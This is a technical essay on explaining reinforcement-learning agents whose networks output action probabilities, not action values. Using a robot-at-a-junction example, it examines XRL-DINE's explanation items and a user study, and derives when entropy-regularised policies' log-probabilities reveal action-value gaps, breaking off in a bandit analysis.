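# Explaining reinforcement learning policies that output action probabilities instead of action values

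## Action values, action probabilities and what counts as an explanation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error, using a numerical reward as feedback. Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of how to make the agent's behaviour understandable to people. Most agents today rely on neural networks, and nobody can trace how a network reached a decision by reading its weights. Developers still have to debug these agents, and experts hesitate to trust a system they cannot inspect. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) adds that laws such as the EU's data protection regulation may require explanations.

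Many explanation methods use the agent's action values, its estimates of how much reward each action will bring in the long run. A large class of agents has no such estimates. Their networks output a probability for each action, and the agent samples its action from those probabilities. Feit, Metzger and Pohl (2022) write in *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* that XRL-DINE, their technique for explaining software that reconfigures itself while it runs, is "not applicable to policy-based RL" because the action-value function does not exist there.

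### States, rewards and values

Suppose a robot arrives at a junction in a corridor, where it can turn left, turn right or wait. Everything the robot observes at that moment (its position, its battery charge, the obstacles ahead) makes up the state, s. Each option is an action, a. After every action the robot enters a new state and receives a reward, r, a number that scores the immediate result according to a rule the robot's designer wrote.

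What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 to the return.

The agent's rule for acting is its policy, π. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes deterministic policies, which map each state to one action, from stochastic policies, which map each state to a probability distribution over actions, π(a|s). Three quantities describe how well a policy does, and Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, set them out in the usual form:

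- The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.
- The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy also picks the first action. It is the average of the action values, with the policy's own probabilities as weights: V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a).
- The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is how much better an action is than that average.

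Suppose the action values at the junction are 10 for left, 9 for right and 2 for waiting. A robot that always takes the best action has a state value of 10, and the advantages are 0, −1 and −8. A second robot has the same action values but turns left with probability 0.731, turns right with probability 0.269 and waits with probability 0.0002. Its state value is about 9.73 because it sometimes takes the slightly worse turn, and the advantages become 0.27, −0.73 and −7.73.

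These definitions apply to any policy, deterministic or stochastic, however the agent learned it, so the wording of Feit and colleagues is too strong if taken literally. A policy-based agent has an action-value function even if no one has estimated it, just as a bent coin has a probability of landing heads even if no one has estimated that. The agent may, however, lack a network that computes the function.

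### Agents that output values

The best-known value-based agent is the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained on seven Atari video games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its input is a stack of the last four screen images. Its output layer has one unit for each valid action (between 4 and 18, depending on the game), and each unit gives the predicted value of its action. One pass through the network therefore gives the values of all the actions, including those the agent does not choose. At the junction, the output would be (10, 9, 2).

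Training pushes each prediction towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The agent takes the action with the highest output, except that during training it explores by picking an action at random with a small probability ε (the ε-greedy rule). With ε = 0.1, the junction robot would turn left about 93 times in 100 and take each other option about 3 times, so a value-based agent can behave randomly too. This randomness comes from a rule outside the network, and the action values only determine which action is best.

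An action value is in units of the reward the agent trained on. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, because scores differ so much from game to game. Anyone who shows a user an action value of 10 from their network therefore has to know that it refers to scoring events, not points.

### Agents that output probabilities

A policy network for the junction also has three output units, but they give logits, which are raw scores without a unit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all three. Logits of 3, 2 and −5 give probabilities of (0.731, 0.269, 0.0002). Logits of 10, 9 and 2 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits affect the result. The example uses these figures to make the two robots comparable.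 Whether a real policy's probabilities relate to its action values in this way depends on how its developers trained it.

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread. For probabilities p, it is −Σ p ln p, which is 0.58 for the junction robot. It would be 0 if one action had all the probability, and 1.10 if all three actions were equally likely.

Many robots choose from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles, so their policies can't list a probability for every action. They usually use a Gaussian policy instead, where the agent draws its action from a bell curve. If the mean is 40 degrees to the left and the standard deviation is 5 degrees, about two thirds of the draws fall between 35 and 45 degrees to the left. The height of the curve at one angle is a density, not a probability. The curve's entropy depends only on its width and is negative when the curve is very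 narrow.

Agents of this kind learn by policy gradient methods, which adjust the network's weights θ in the direction that makes good actions more probable. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common estimate of that direction:

ĝ = Ê[ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ|sₜ) · Âₜ ]

Here πθ(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the network with weights θ gave to the action the agent took at time t. The gradient ∇θ is the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. Âₜ is an estimate of the action's advantage, and Ê is the average over a batch of recorded steps. A positive advantage makes the action more probable next time, and a negative one makes it less probable.

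Suppose the junction robot turns right and does better than usual, with an estimated advantage of 2. For a softmax policy, the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability with respect to the logits is 1 minus the action's probability for the chosen action, and minus the action's probability for each of the others, which gives (−0.731, 0.731, −0.0002). If the learning rate is 0.1 and the update acts on the logits directly, the left logit falls by 0.146 and the right logit rises by the same amount. The probability of turning right increases from 0.269 to 0.330. The training program then discards the advantage estimate. The finished policy network holds the accumulated effect of many such updates but no record of their sizes.

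Policy gradient methods differ in how they compute Â. REINFORCE, the simplest, uses the return that followed the action and has no value network. *Intelligent Explorations of the String Theory Landscape* (2022), a physics paper that applies the method, describes the aim as a policy that can select actions "without consulting a value function". Returns vary a lot from one run to the next, and a common remedy is to subtract an estimate of V(s) from them. The network that learns this estimate is called the critic, and the policy network is called the actor.

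Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), Schulman and colleagues' method, normally uses a critic for V. It also limits how far one update can move the policy. With their preferred setting, once a good action's probability reaches 1.2 times its old value, raising it further does not improve the objective. The step from 0.269 to 0.330 would have gone slightly past that limit. In its simplest form, the advantage estimate is rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present one. This requires a reward and a next state that the agent has already seen, so it gives an estimate only for the action the agent took, not for the turn it did not take.

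Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), described by Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, trains a critic for Q instead. This critic can estimate the value of any action in a given state, including actions the agent did not choose. But the agent's objective is reward plus α times the policy's entropy, where the temperature α sets how much randomness counts relative to reward. The critic's values therefore estimate future reward plus the entropy bonuses of later steps.

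| Agent | Output of the network that selects the action | What the critic adds, if someone keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | One action value for each action | No separate critic |
| REINFORCE | Probabilities, or the parameters of a Gaussian | No critic in the basic method |
| PPO | Probabilities, or the mean of a Gaussian | One state value V(s) |
| SAC | Mean and covariance of a Gaussian | One soft action value for each state and action put to it |

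Neither PPO nor SAC needs its critic to act, so a developer can deploy the policy network alone without changing the robot's behavior.

There are good reasons to accept these agents despite what they leave out. Value-based methods suit short lists of discrete actions, as Qing and colleagues note, whereas policy-based methods also handle continuous control. Some problems have no good deterministic solution. In rock-paper-scissors, an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the optimal policy plays each move with probability 1/3. These agents are also widely used. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a four-legged walking robot and a robotic hand with SAC. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO, which has a learned value function, as background to its own training method. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the actions are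 the possible next tokens, or pieces of words. Some methods for training language models use no critic, so an explainer has only the probabilities to work with.

### What counts as an explanation

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an explanation. Qing and colleagues cite one definition based on how well a person can understand the agent's decision, and another based on how consistently a person can predict the result. The two definitions lead to different conclusions at the junction, where a user who sees (0.731, 0.269, 0.0002) can predict the next turn as well as anyone could but still has no idea why left is the most likely turn.

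Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, distinguish two senses of "explanation". It can be the process of working out the causes of an outcome and passing that knowledge to a listener, or it can be the product of that process. By that standard, the charts and markers on a dashboard like theirs are aids to explanation, not explanations themselves. "Explanation item" here means one such aid, a single quantity or statement shown to a user, such as "this decision mattered" or "cost decided it". A method may be able to supply only some items for a given agent, so it is better to compare methods item by item than as a whole.

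An explanation can also be plausible but wrong, since it may fit the action and have nothing to do with how the network arrived at it. A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the action.

Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by whether they try to explain the whole policy, a sequence of steps, or one action in one situation. The junction belongs in the last group, where four questions naturally come up.

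The value-based robot turned left because left had the highest predicted return, 10. This explanation is faithful, because the robot chooses its action by comparing predicted returns, but it does not show what in the state, or which part of the reward, made the number 10. The policy-based robot turned left because its network gave left a probability of 0.731 and the random draw selected left. This explanation is just as faithful but much less informative, because it restates the robot's tendency to turn left without giving a reason for it. In the same state, the policy-based robot turns right about 27% of the time, and chance is then part of the true explanation.

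People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, such as why a policy turned left instead of right. Metzger and colleagues adopt this finding from research on human explanation as a requirement. The action values show that turning right would bring 1 less unit of reward than turning left. The probabilities show that the policy is 2.7 times as likely to turn left as right, but a user cannot tell from this ratio alone whether turning right would have been slightly worse or disastrous.

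With action values, the user can see how much the choice mattered. Left and right differ by only 1, while waiting would have reduced the expected reward by 8. To judge whether 8 is a lot, the user would also need to know how large such differences are in other states. The probability of 0.0002 for waiting shows that the policy has learned to avoid it almost entirely, but the user can't tell from this whether the stakes were high, because the output contains no amounts of reward.

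Neither output shows what the robot expects to happen. The probabilities concern only the next action. The value of 10 forecasts total discounted reward, but very different futures can produce the same total. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 10 now and a reward of 13.7 three steps later have about the same discounted value. The value therefore doesn't show whether the robot is heading for a charging station or a delivery, or when it will get there.

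## What value-based explanation methods read from the model

The junction robot's action values are 10 for left, 9 for right and 2 for waiting. Few explanation methods use all the kinds of information these values contain. Some only find the largest value. Others subtract one value from another, or compare the best value at the junction with the best value in the next state. An agent that outputs probabilities may support some of these operations but not others, so it helps to sort the methods by how they use the action values.

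### Six needs

A method can need any of the following:

- The order of the actions. "Left is better than right" remains true if the values change from (10, 9, 2) to (3, 2, 1).
- The size of the action gap, which is the difference between two action values in the same state. "Waiting is far worse than either turn" depends on these differences. Adding 100 to all three values leaves them as they were.
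- The value of the state compared with other states. "The junction is a better place to be than the dead end" requires V(s) for both places but no values for single actions. Adding 100 to the junction's values alone would ruin this comparison.
- An absolute scale in reward units. "Turning right costs 1 unit of reward" becomes false if someone multiplies every value by 3, although the order of the actions, the relative sizes of the gaps and the ranking of the states all stay the same.
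- A split by reward component. "Right is faster but uses more battery" requires separate action values for each term of the reward.
- Selection by Q. "The robot turned left because left had the highest value" is true only if the agent compares action values in order to act. This is a fact about the agent, and nobody can supply it afterwards by estimating Q.

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) describes several earlier methods. HIGHLIGHTS, by Amir and Amir, builds video summaries from the states with the largest differences between action values. Huang and colleagues show users "critical states", where one action is worth much more than the others. Khan and colleagues fill sentence templates that contrast the expected return of the best action with that of its alternatives. Elizalde and colleagues built a training assistant that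 names the best action after an operator makes a mistake and highlights the variable that raises the state value most. Juozapaitis and colleagues use reward decomposition to learn separate action values for each reward component, and show these values side by side.

The table lists these methods alongside Sequeira and Gervasio's own and the three items of XRL-DINE, the technique for self-adaptive software. It marks the order of the actions only for methods that have to name a best action.

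| Method | Order | Gap | State value | Reward units | Split | Selection by Q | Other input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and infrequent situations | – | – | – | – | – | – | Visit counts |
| Certain and uncertain executions | – | – | – | – | – | – | Action counts or π |
| Minima and maxima | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | Transition model |
| Likely sequences to maxima | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | Transition model, action counts or π |
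| HIGHLIGHTS | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Critical states | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Templates (Khan and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | State-visit frequencies |
| Operator training (Elizalde and colleagues) | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – | Hand-made knowledge base |
| Reward decomposition | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| XRL-DINE: Important Interaction | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
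| XRL-DINE: Reward Channel Extremum | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | Environment model |
| XRL-DINE: Reward Channel Dominance | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

A value-based method can pick out moments worth watching even if the agent doesn't use Q to choose its actions, but it can give the agent's reason for an action only if the agent used Q to choose it.

### Interestingness elements

Sequeira and Gervasio start from a record of the agent's interaction with its environment. They count how often the agent visited each state, n(s), and how often it took each action there, n(s,a), and they record which state came next. They use these counts and the state values to extract "interestingness elements", moments that may help a person judge what the agent can and cannot do.

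Frequent and infrequent situations are the states with the highest and lowest visit counts. Certain and uncertain executions depend on how widely the agent's actions spread within a state. The measure of spread is the evenness of the action distribution:

ξ(s) = −Σₐ p(a|s) ln p(a|s) / ln N

Here N is the number of actions, and p(a|s) = n(s,a)/n(s) is the share of visits on which the agent took action a. The formula divides the entropy by its largest possible value, so the result ranges from 0 to 1. A policy-based junction robot that turned left on 731 of 1,000 visits and right on the other 269 would have an evenness of about 0.53.

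A local minimum is a state whose value is no higher than that of any state that followed it in the record, and a local maximum is one whose value is no lower. The framework also searches for the most likely path from a minimum to a maximum, and it ranks the possible destinations by the path's probability times the destination's value. This ranking depends on where zero is set on the value scale. For example, a destination worth 20 that the agent reaches with probability 0.5 ranks above one worth 10 with probability 0.9, but the order reverses if every value rises by 10.

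To test the elements, Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents on Frogger, a video game in which the player moves frogs across a road and a river. One agent was well tuned, one saw cars from too far away, and one received a reward of −10,000 instead of −200 for dying in the river. In 2,000 test games, the third agent never died in the river but also never got past the first level. Participants watched short videos built from different elements and judged what each agent was good at. Videos that showed only good moments or only bad ones could give participants the wrong expectations. Videos of frequent and infrequent states gave participants a correct impression of the agent's general ability.

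Visit counts don't involve action values, so this result should carry over to policy-based agents. But the counts are only useful if states repeat. A Frogger state consisted of four features with six possible values each, so there were at most 1,296 states. A robot with a camera hardly ever receives the same image twice, so its developer would first have to group similar states.

### From action frequencies to action values

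XRL-DINE uses the same certainty measure but computes it from different numbers. Feit and colleagues point out that a value-based agent always takes the same action in a given state once training has converged, so action counts would lead to the same explanation everywhere. Random exploration does not solve the problem, because with ε = 0.1 the value-based junction robot has an evenness of 0.27 in every state, whether the action gap is 1 or 1,000.

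Feit and colleagues therefore apply the evenness formula to normalised action values. The result depends on how much the values differ, so they replace the word "certain" with "important".

Sequeira and Gervasio used action counts, but noted that their measure could also take the policy itself, for policy-based methods, or normalised action values. The item that XRL-DINE computes from Q was therefore originally a measure on action frequencies, and in that form it can use a policy network's probabilities without adaptation.

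### The three items of XRL-DINE

XRL-DINE requires a reward that is a sum of components, which Feit and colleagues call reward channels. Each channel has its own network, or sub-agent, which estimates action values for that channel alone. The agent adds up the channels' values and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the junction robot's reward has one channel for speed and one for saving energy:

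| Channel | Left | Right | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Energy | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 2 |

Reward Channel Dominance is a chart of this table. The absolute version shows the values unchanged. The relative version subtracts each channel's worst value from every value in its row, which leaves (3, 6, 0) for speed and (5, 1, 0) for energy. The columns then sum to 8, 7 and 0. The difference between left and right is still 1, and a user can see that energy contributes 5 of the 8 units in favour of left. The subtraction removes each channel's absolute level, so Feit and colleagues show both versions.

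Important Interaction marks decisions where a channel's values differ widely and the channel's best action is not the one the agent took. At the junction, right is best for speed but the robot turns left, so the second condition is met. The first is met if the inequality of the speed values exceeds a threshold, ρ. If inequality means 1 minus evenness, and normalisation divides each value by the row's sum, the speed values become (0.33, 0.67, 0) and their inequality is 0.42. This exceeds the prototype's default threshold of 0.3, so the dashboard would mark the decision.

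Feit and colleagues want the item to reflect differences between actions, not the general level of the values. It does so only under some normalisations, and their description does not specify which one they use. If every speed value were 100 higher, turning right would still be better for speed by the same amount, but dividing by the sum would produce an inequality below 0.001 and the mark would disappear. A softmax would give an inequality of 0.81 with or without the increase.

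Metzger and colleagues added a sentence template to this item in 2023. For the junction, the template would produce the explanation that turning right would serve speed, but turning left is currently more important to save energy. They also renamed the item "Uncertain Action", although it detects a conflict between goals, and left the calculation almost unchanged. The new name is confusing because widely differing values now count as uncertainty, whereas in Sequeira and Gervasio's measure a distribution concentrated on one action counts as certainty.

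Reward Channel Extremum marks local high and low points in the value of a state, for the whole agent or for one channel. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the value of the current state as the highest action value there, V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a).
2. Predict the next state for every possible action.
3. Compute the value of each predicted state in the same way.
4. Mark a minimum if all the predicted states are better than the current one by more than a threshold φ, and a maximum if they are all worse by more than φ.

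Suppose the predicted states after left, right and waiting are worth 12, 11 and 10.5, while the junction is worth 10. The junction is then a local minimum at the prototype's default φ of 0.1, but not at φ = 1. Waiting leads to a better state even though its action value is only 2, which can happen if the robot receives a large penalty for blocking the corridor. The item compares only the values of the states the robot can reach and leaves out the rewards for getting there.

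A DQN cannot predict the next state, so XRL-DINE has to learn an environment model. Feit and colleagues train a feed-forward network on the replay memory, which stores past experience for training as (state, action, reward, next state) records. The network takes the state and action as input and outputs the next state. The marks on the dashboard therefore depend on the accuracy of a second network that plays no part in the agent's decisions.

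### A web application with three goals

Feit and colleagues tried XRL-DINE on SWIM, a simulated web application with changing numbers of visitors. The agent can add or remove a server, raise or lower a "dimmer" that controls how many pages include optional content, or do nothing. Optional content brings in more revenue but takes more computing power. The reward is 4 times user satisfaction plus 2 times revenue plus a negative cost term, and every change to the system carries a small penalty. The agent was a Double DQN with separate action values for user satisfaction, revenue and cost.

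Their main example starts at time step 22,575, after learning had settled. When the number of requests rose, the agent lowered the dimmer and kept fewer servers running, which gave up revenue for user satisfaction and lower costs. For much of the episode, adding a server had the highest value in the revenue channel, and the dashboard's Important Interaction row showed this alternative. In the second half, removing a server was often best for the cost channel.

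The dominance chart for one step shows why the agent chose to do nothing over adding a server, which came a close second. User satisfaction contributed most to the chosen action, but would not have put it ahead without the small contribution from costs. A developer who disagrees with this choice can tell from the split which reward weight to reconsider, but could not tell from a list of three total values.

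There is good reason to consider this explanation faithful, because the agent chooses actions by adding up the channels and taking the highest total. However, the prototype uses the ε-greedy rule, which sometimes picks an action at random. The totals don't determine those actions, but the dashboard can still draw the chart for them.

The application covers a single system, and Feit and colleagues chose the examples themselves. They also counted how many marks the dashboard would show over 62,000 time steps. Depending on ρ, it marked from almost none of the decisions to all of them. They treated this number as an indirect sign of the user's mental workload and called for user studies to find out whether the information helps.

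### The study of 54 software engineers

Metzger and colleagues ran such a study online in early 2023 with 54 participants, 82% of whom were students or researchers. The participants received the dashboard for 21 time steps of SWIM but not the reward function. They answered eight single-choice questions about why the system was in a particular state, why the agent had chosen one action over another and how certain it was, and which goals it was pursuing.

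On average, participants answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 21% for random guessing. A third got all eight right. They scored lowest, at 72%, on the questions about the choice between actions and the agent's certainty, which most clearly call for action values. Only 22 participants passed all the control questions on the introductory material, and they scored 82%.

Doing better than guessing is weak evidence that the explanations help, because the dashboard also plots the state of the system, the rewards and the sequence of actions, and a participant might answer some of the questions from these alone. Metzger and colleagues decided against a comparison group because they thought people without XRL-DINE would have "no realistic chance" of understanding the agent's decisions, which would make the comparison unfair. But that is a prediction, and a comparison group would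 test it.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), the control group saw only the agent's actions, their consequences and the score, while other groups also saw reward decomposition bars, maps of the agent's visual attention, or both. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends including a "No Explanation" condition in any study to check whether users' performance is close to random or biased in certain cases.

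The version that Metzger and colleagues published in a journal in 2024 does have a control group. It involved 73 engineers, and only the treatment group could use XRL-DINE. This design can show whether the dashboard as a whole helps, but not which part of it does. The parts matter more for a policy-based agent, because a developer may be able to provide only some of them. A study could give each group a different part, and Metzger and colleagues had suggested a comparison of this kind in 2023. No experiment described here compares XRL-DINE with another explanation tool.

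### Which items need Q

Feit and colleagues exclude policy-based agents, which their own institute, paluno, works with. According to paluno's *artificial intelligence takes over the job of software engineers*, the institute's team chose policy-based learning for self-adaptive software so that engineers don't have to tune the exploration rate by hand.

Metzger and colleagues return to policy-based agents in their 2023 list of possible enhancements. They explain that a stochastic policy keeps trying different actions, so it can adapt when the environment changes, for example when someone replaces the servers with weaker machines. With a value-based agent, someone would have to notice the change and raise ε again. In this passage, they do not propose a way to explain stochastic policies. They also list conversational explanations as a possible enhancement. *An AI Chatbot for Explaining Deep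 Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Service-oriented Systems* (2023) implements this idea in Chat4XAI, which uses ChatGPT to put explanations into natural language.

The blanket exclusion is too broad, because the three items do not all need the same things.

Reward Channel Extremum needs state values and an environment model. It uses the highest action value as the state value only because a DQN doesn't output state values itself. A PPO agent's critic estimates state values directly, so a developer who has kept the critic can already mark high and low points for the agent as a whole. Marking them for individual reward channels would require a critic with one output per channel.

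Such a critic might even be more accurate than XRL-DINE's calculation. At the junction, XRL-DINE would set the speed channel's state value at 6, the value of turning right. But the robot turns left and can expect a speed reward of 3, which is what a critic trained on the speed rewards of the robot's actual behaviour would estimate.

The environment model is harder to replace. PPO does not need a replay memory, so the developer would have to record the transitions separately, and the record would contain very few examples of actions the policy avoids. The junction robot waits with a probability of 0.0002, or about 200 times in a million visits, whereas an ε-greedy robot with ε = 0.1 waits about 33,000 times. A single bad prediction can change whether an extremum is identified, because all the predicted states must be better or all must be worse.

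Important Interaction needs Q only to split the agent's preferences by reward channel. Without channels, the evenness of the action probabilities can be computed directly from the policy's output, but it measures how variably the agent acts and does not by itself establish how much the choice matters. Channels cannot be compared this way because a policy network produces one distribution for the whole reward. For example, the probabilities (0.731, 0.269, 0.0002) do not show whether the action "right" is better for speed.

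XRL-DINE's speed values give the speed reward the robot would collect if it turned right once and then went back to its usual behaviour. A developer could instead train a second policy on the speed reward alone and see which way it turns, but that policy would pursue speed at every later step too.

Reward Channel Dominance needs a Q-value for every action in every reward channel. A critic that estimates V cannot supply these, even with separate outputs for speed and energy, because it gives one number per channel for the junction and none for the individual turns. The developer would have to estimate the action values separately. If the estimates were accurate, the chart would correctly show what each turn leads to in speed and energy. It would not show how the agent chose, because a PPO network does not add up these values to choose a turn.

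## When action probabilities reveal action values

Some kinds of training let a developer calculate the differences between action values from a policy network's probabilities, so the developer may not have to estimate all the values from scratch. The junction robot turns left 2.7 times as often as right. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, which matches the 1 unit of reward by which turning left is better than turning right. They match because the example takes its probabilities from a softmax over the action values. A real policy can have the same property if its developers add an entropy bonus to the training objective. This bonus, α times the policy's entropy, discourages the policy from settling on a single action.

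### The identity

O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016), in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning*, work out what a policy looks like once training with an entropy bonus has nothing left to change. Their update moves the network's weights θ in this direction:

Δθ ∝ E[ Q(s,a) ∇θ log π(a|s) ] + α E[ ∇θ H(s) ]

The first term raises the expected return. The second raises H(s), the policy's entropy in state s. Assume that training can set the probabilities in each state freely, as long as they sum to 1. The identity then follows in four steps:

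1. Move a small amount of probability, ε, from turning right to turning left. The expected return changes by ε(Q(s,left) − Q(s,right)), and the entropy changes by ε(log π(right|s) − log π(left|s)).
2. At convergence no such move improves the objective, so the change in return and α times the change in entropy must cancel. Therefore Q(s,left) − Q(s,right) = α(log π(left|s) − log π(right|s)).
3. The same is true of every pair of actions, so Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s) has one value, c(s), for all the actions in the state.
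4. Average this expression over the actions, with the policy's probabilities as weights. Q becomes V(s) and −log π becomes H(s), so c(s) = V(s) + αH(s).

Substituting c(s) into step 3 gives the identity:

Q(s,a) = V(s) + α(log π(a|s) + H(s))

Everything after V(s) is the advantage. With α = 1, an entropy of 0.58 and a state value of 9.73, the junction robot's probabilities return the original action values:

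| Action | Probability | log π | Advantage (log π + 0.58) | Action value (advantage + 9.73) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.731 | −0.31 | 0.27 | 10 |
| Right | 0.269 | −1.31 | −0.73 | 9 |
| Wait | 0.000245 | −8.31 | −7.73 | 2 |

Calculating the gaps of 1 and 8 requires only the probabilities and α. The state value V must come from another source, such as a PPO critic, because the probabilities alone determine neither V nor α (the next section gives the proof). Rounding small probabilities can also distort the gaps. If a dashboard rounds the probability of waiting to 0.0002, the calculated gap between left and waiting is 8.2 instead of 8. A developer can avoid this error by taking the log-probabilities directly from the network.

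### Two kinds of entropy bonus

Developers add entropy to the objective in two ways, which *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) calls "naive" and "proper". The Q in the identity means something different in each. With the naive bonus, which is common in policy gradient methods, each update accounts for the entropy in the current state but ignores the action's effect on later entropy. The returns contain only rewards, so Q is the ordinary action value. O'Donoghue and colleagues derived the identity for this case.

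With the proper bonus, also known as maximum-entropy training, the bonuses of all later steps are part of the return. SAC trains this way. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that the best policy for this objective satisfies

Q*(s,a) = V*(s) + α log π*(a|s)

The separate entropy term no longer appears because V* already includes the current step's entropy bonus. Q* includes the bonuses from all later steps, so it is a "soft" action value that combines reward with future randomness.

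This difference can make an explanation rank the actions in the wrong order. Suppose that a right turn at the junction leads to a hall with four equally good exits, and a left turn leads to a corridor with no choices. The ordinary action values are still 10 for left and 9 for right. In the hall, the best policy under either bonus picks each exit with probability 1/4, which gives an entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, maximum-entropy training adds 0.9 × 1.39 ≈ 1.25 to the value of turning right and nothing to the value of turning left. The soft values are therefore 10 for left and 10.25 for right, so the robot turns right about 56% of the time. A user who took the log-probabilities as ordinary action values would conclude that turning right earns 0.25 more reward than turning left, when it earns 1 less.

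An explainer has to look at the training code to learn which bonus the developers used, because the agent's scores are unlikely to show it. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel trained an actor-critic agent on Atari games with each bonus, using α = 0.01 and 320 million frames, and the proper version scored the same as the other or possibly better.

Nachum and colleagues also prove a converse that is useful as a test. In an environment where each action has one certain result, s′, they consider the equation

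α log π(a|s) = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If a policy and a state-value function satisfy this equation for every state and action, both are optimal for the maximum-entropy objective. A developer who has kept a soft critic can therefore compare the two sides on recorded steps. If they differ, the policy or the critic is not optimal, and the log-probabilities do not reliably give action values. When an action can lead to more than one next state, the right-hand side must be averaged over the possible next states.

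### What the identity takes for granted

The derivation assumes that training has converged. Earlier, the junction robot turned right, did better than usual and raised its probability of turning right from 0.269 to 0.330. With α = 1, the identity would give a gap of 1 between the action values of left and right before this update and 0.71 after it, although the corridor was the same. An entropy bonus would pull the probabilities back over time, but each lucky or unlucky run would disturb them again. If a policy learns from samples at a constant learning rate, its probabilities therefore at best fluctuate around the values that satisfy the identity.

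*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that training with an entropy bonus approaches its final policy exponentially fast, at a speed that depends on the current policy. The proof covers only exact gradients and policies that store a separate logit for every state and action.

A neural network computes all its logits from shared weights. O'Donoghue and colleagues say this makes the identity unlikely to hold exactly, though it may hold approximately if the network is well suited to the task. Suppose the robot's sensors cannot distinguish two junctions, which it visits equally often. Left is better by 1 at the first and by 3 at the second. The network has to give the same probabilities at both, and with α = 1 the best log-odds it can give (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities) is 2. The identity then gives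 a gap of 2 at both junctions, which is wrong at each. If the robot visits the first junction nine times as often as the second, the gap it gives becomes 1.2.

*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) makes the same point about policies whose logits are weighted sums of a few features. Such a policy cannot approximate every possible distribution over actions, and its logits might not be close to the true average rewards.

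Gaussian policies are even less flexible. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, so the action values it implies always fall with the square of the distance from the mean. If the mean is 40 degrees to the left and the standard deviation is 5 degrees, the log-density at both 30 and 50 degrees is 2 lower than at the mean. With α = 1, both angles therefore appear to be worth 2 units of reward less than the mean, even if there is a wall at 50 degrees and open floor at 30.

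The identity also requires a known, constant α, in the same units as the rewards used in the update. Many PPO implementations divide the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 5, the correct α for the identity is 5 times the value in the settings file. Because the standard deviation changes from batch to batch, this α does too.

Finally, the agent has to visit the state. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that, for a softmax policy with a separate logit for each action in each state, the gradient for a logit is proportional to how often the agent visits the state, multiplied by the action's probability there and by its advantage. The policy therefore learns about 1,000 times more slowly at a junction that accounts for 1 step in 10,000 than at one that accounts for 1 step in 10. The paper proves convergence assuming that training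 can start in any state, and leaves open whether the policy would converge otherwise. In a state the agent has never visited, the probabilities depend on the initial weights and on what the network learned elsewhere. This is a serious limitation because people are likely to ask for explanations in unusual situations.

The action's probability also matters. The gap of 8 is the most striking number in the explanation, but it takes the longest to become accurate because the robot hardly ever waits.

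### What happens without the bonus

Without an entropy bonus, the best policy usually puts all its probability on one action. A softmax can only approach this by moving its logits further and further apart. The log-odds therefore keep growing as long as training continues, and their final size depends on when the developer stopped.

A bandit shows this exactly. A bandit is a problem with one state, where each action brings a reward and nothing follows. Mei and colleagues give the softmax gradient for this case: each logit changes in proportion to π(a)(r(a) − r̄), where r̄ is the policy's average reward. Suppose there are two actions, with a gap of Δ between their rewards, and the better one has probability p. Its logit rises at the rate p(1 − p)Δ and the other logit falls at the same rate, so the log-odds, x, grow at the rate 2p(1 − p)Δ. If the actions start with equal probabilities and the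 learning rate is small, the solution is

x + sinh x = Δ · t

Here t is the learning rate times the number of updates, and sinh x is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. The gap and the training time appear only as a product, so neither can be worked out from the log-odds alone.

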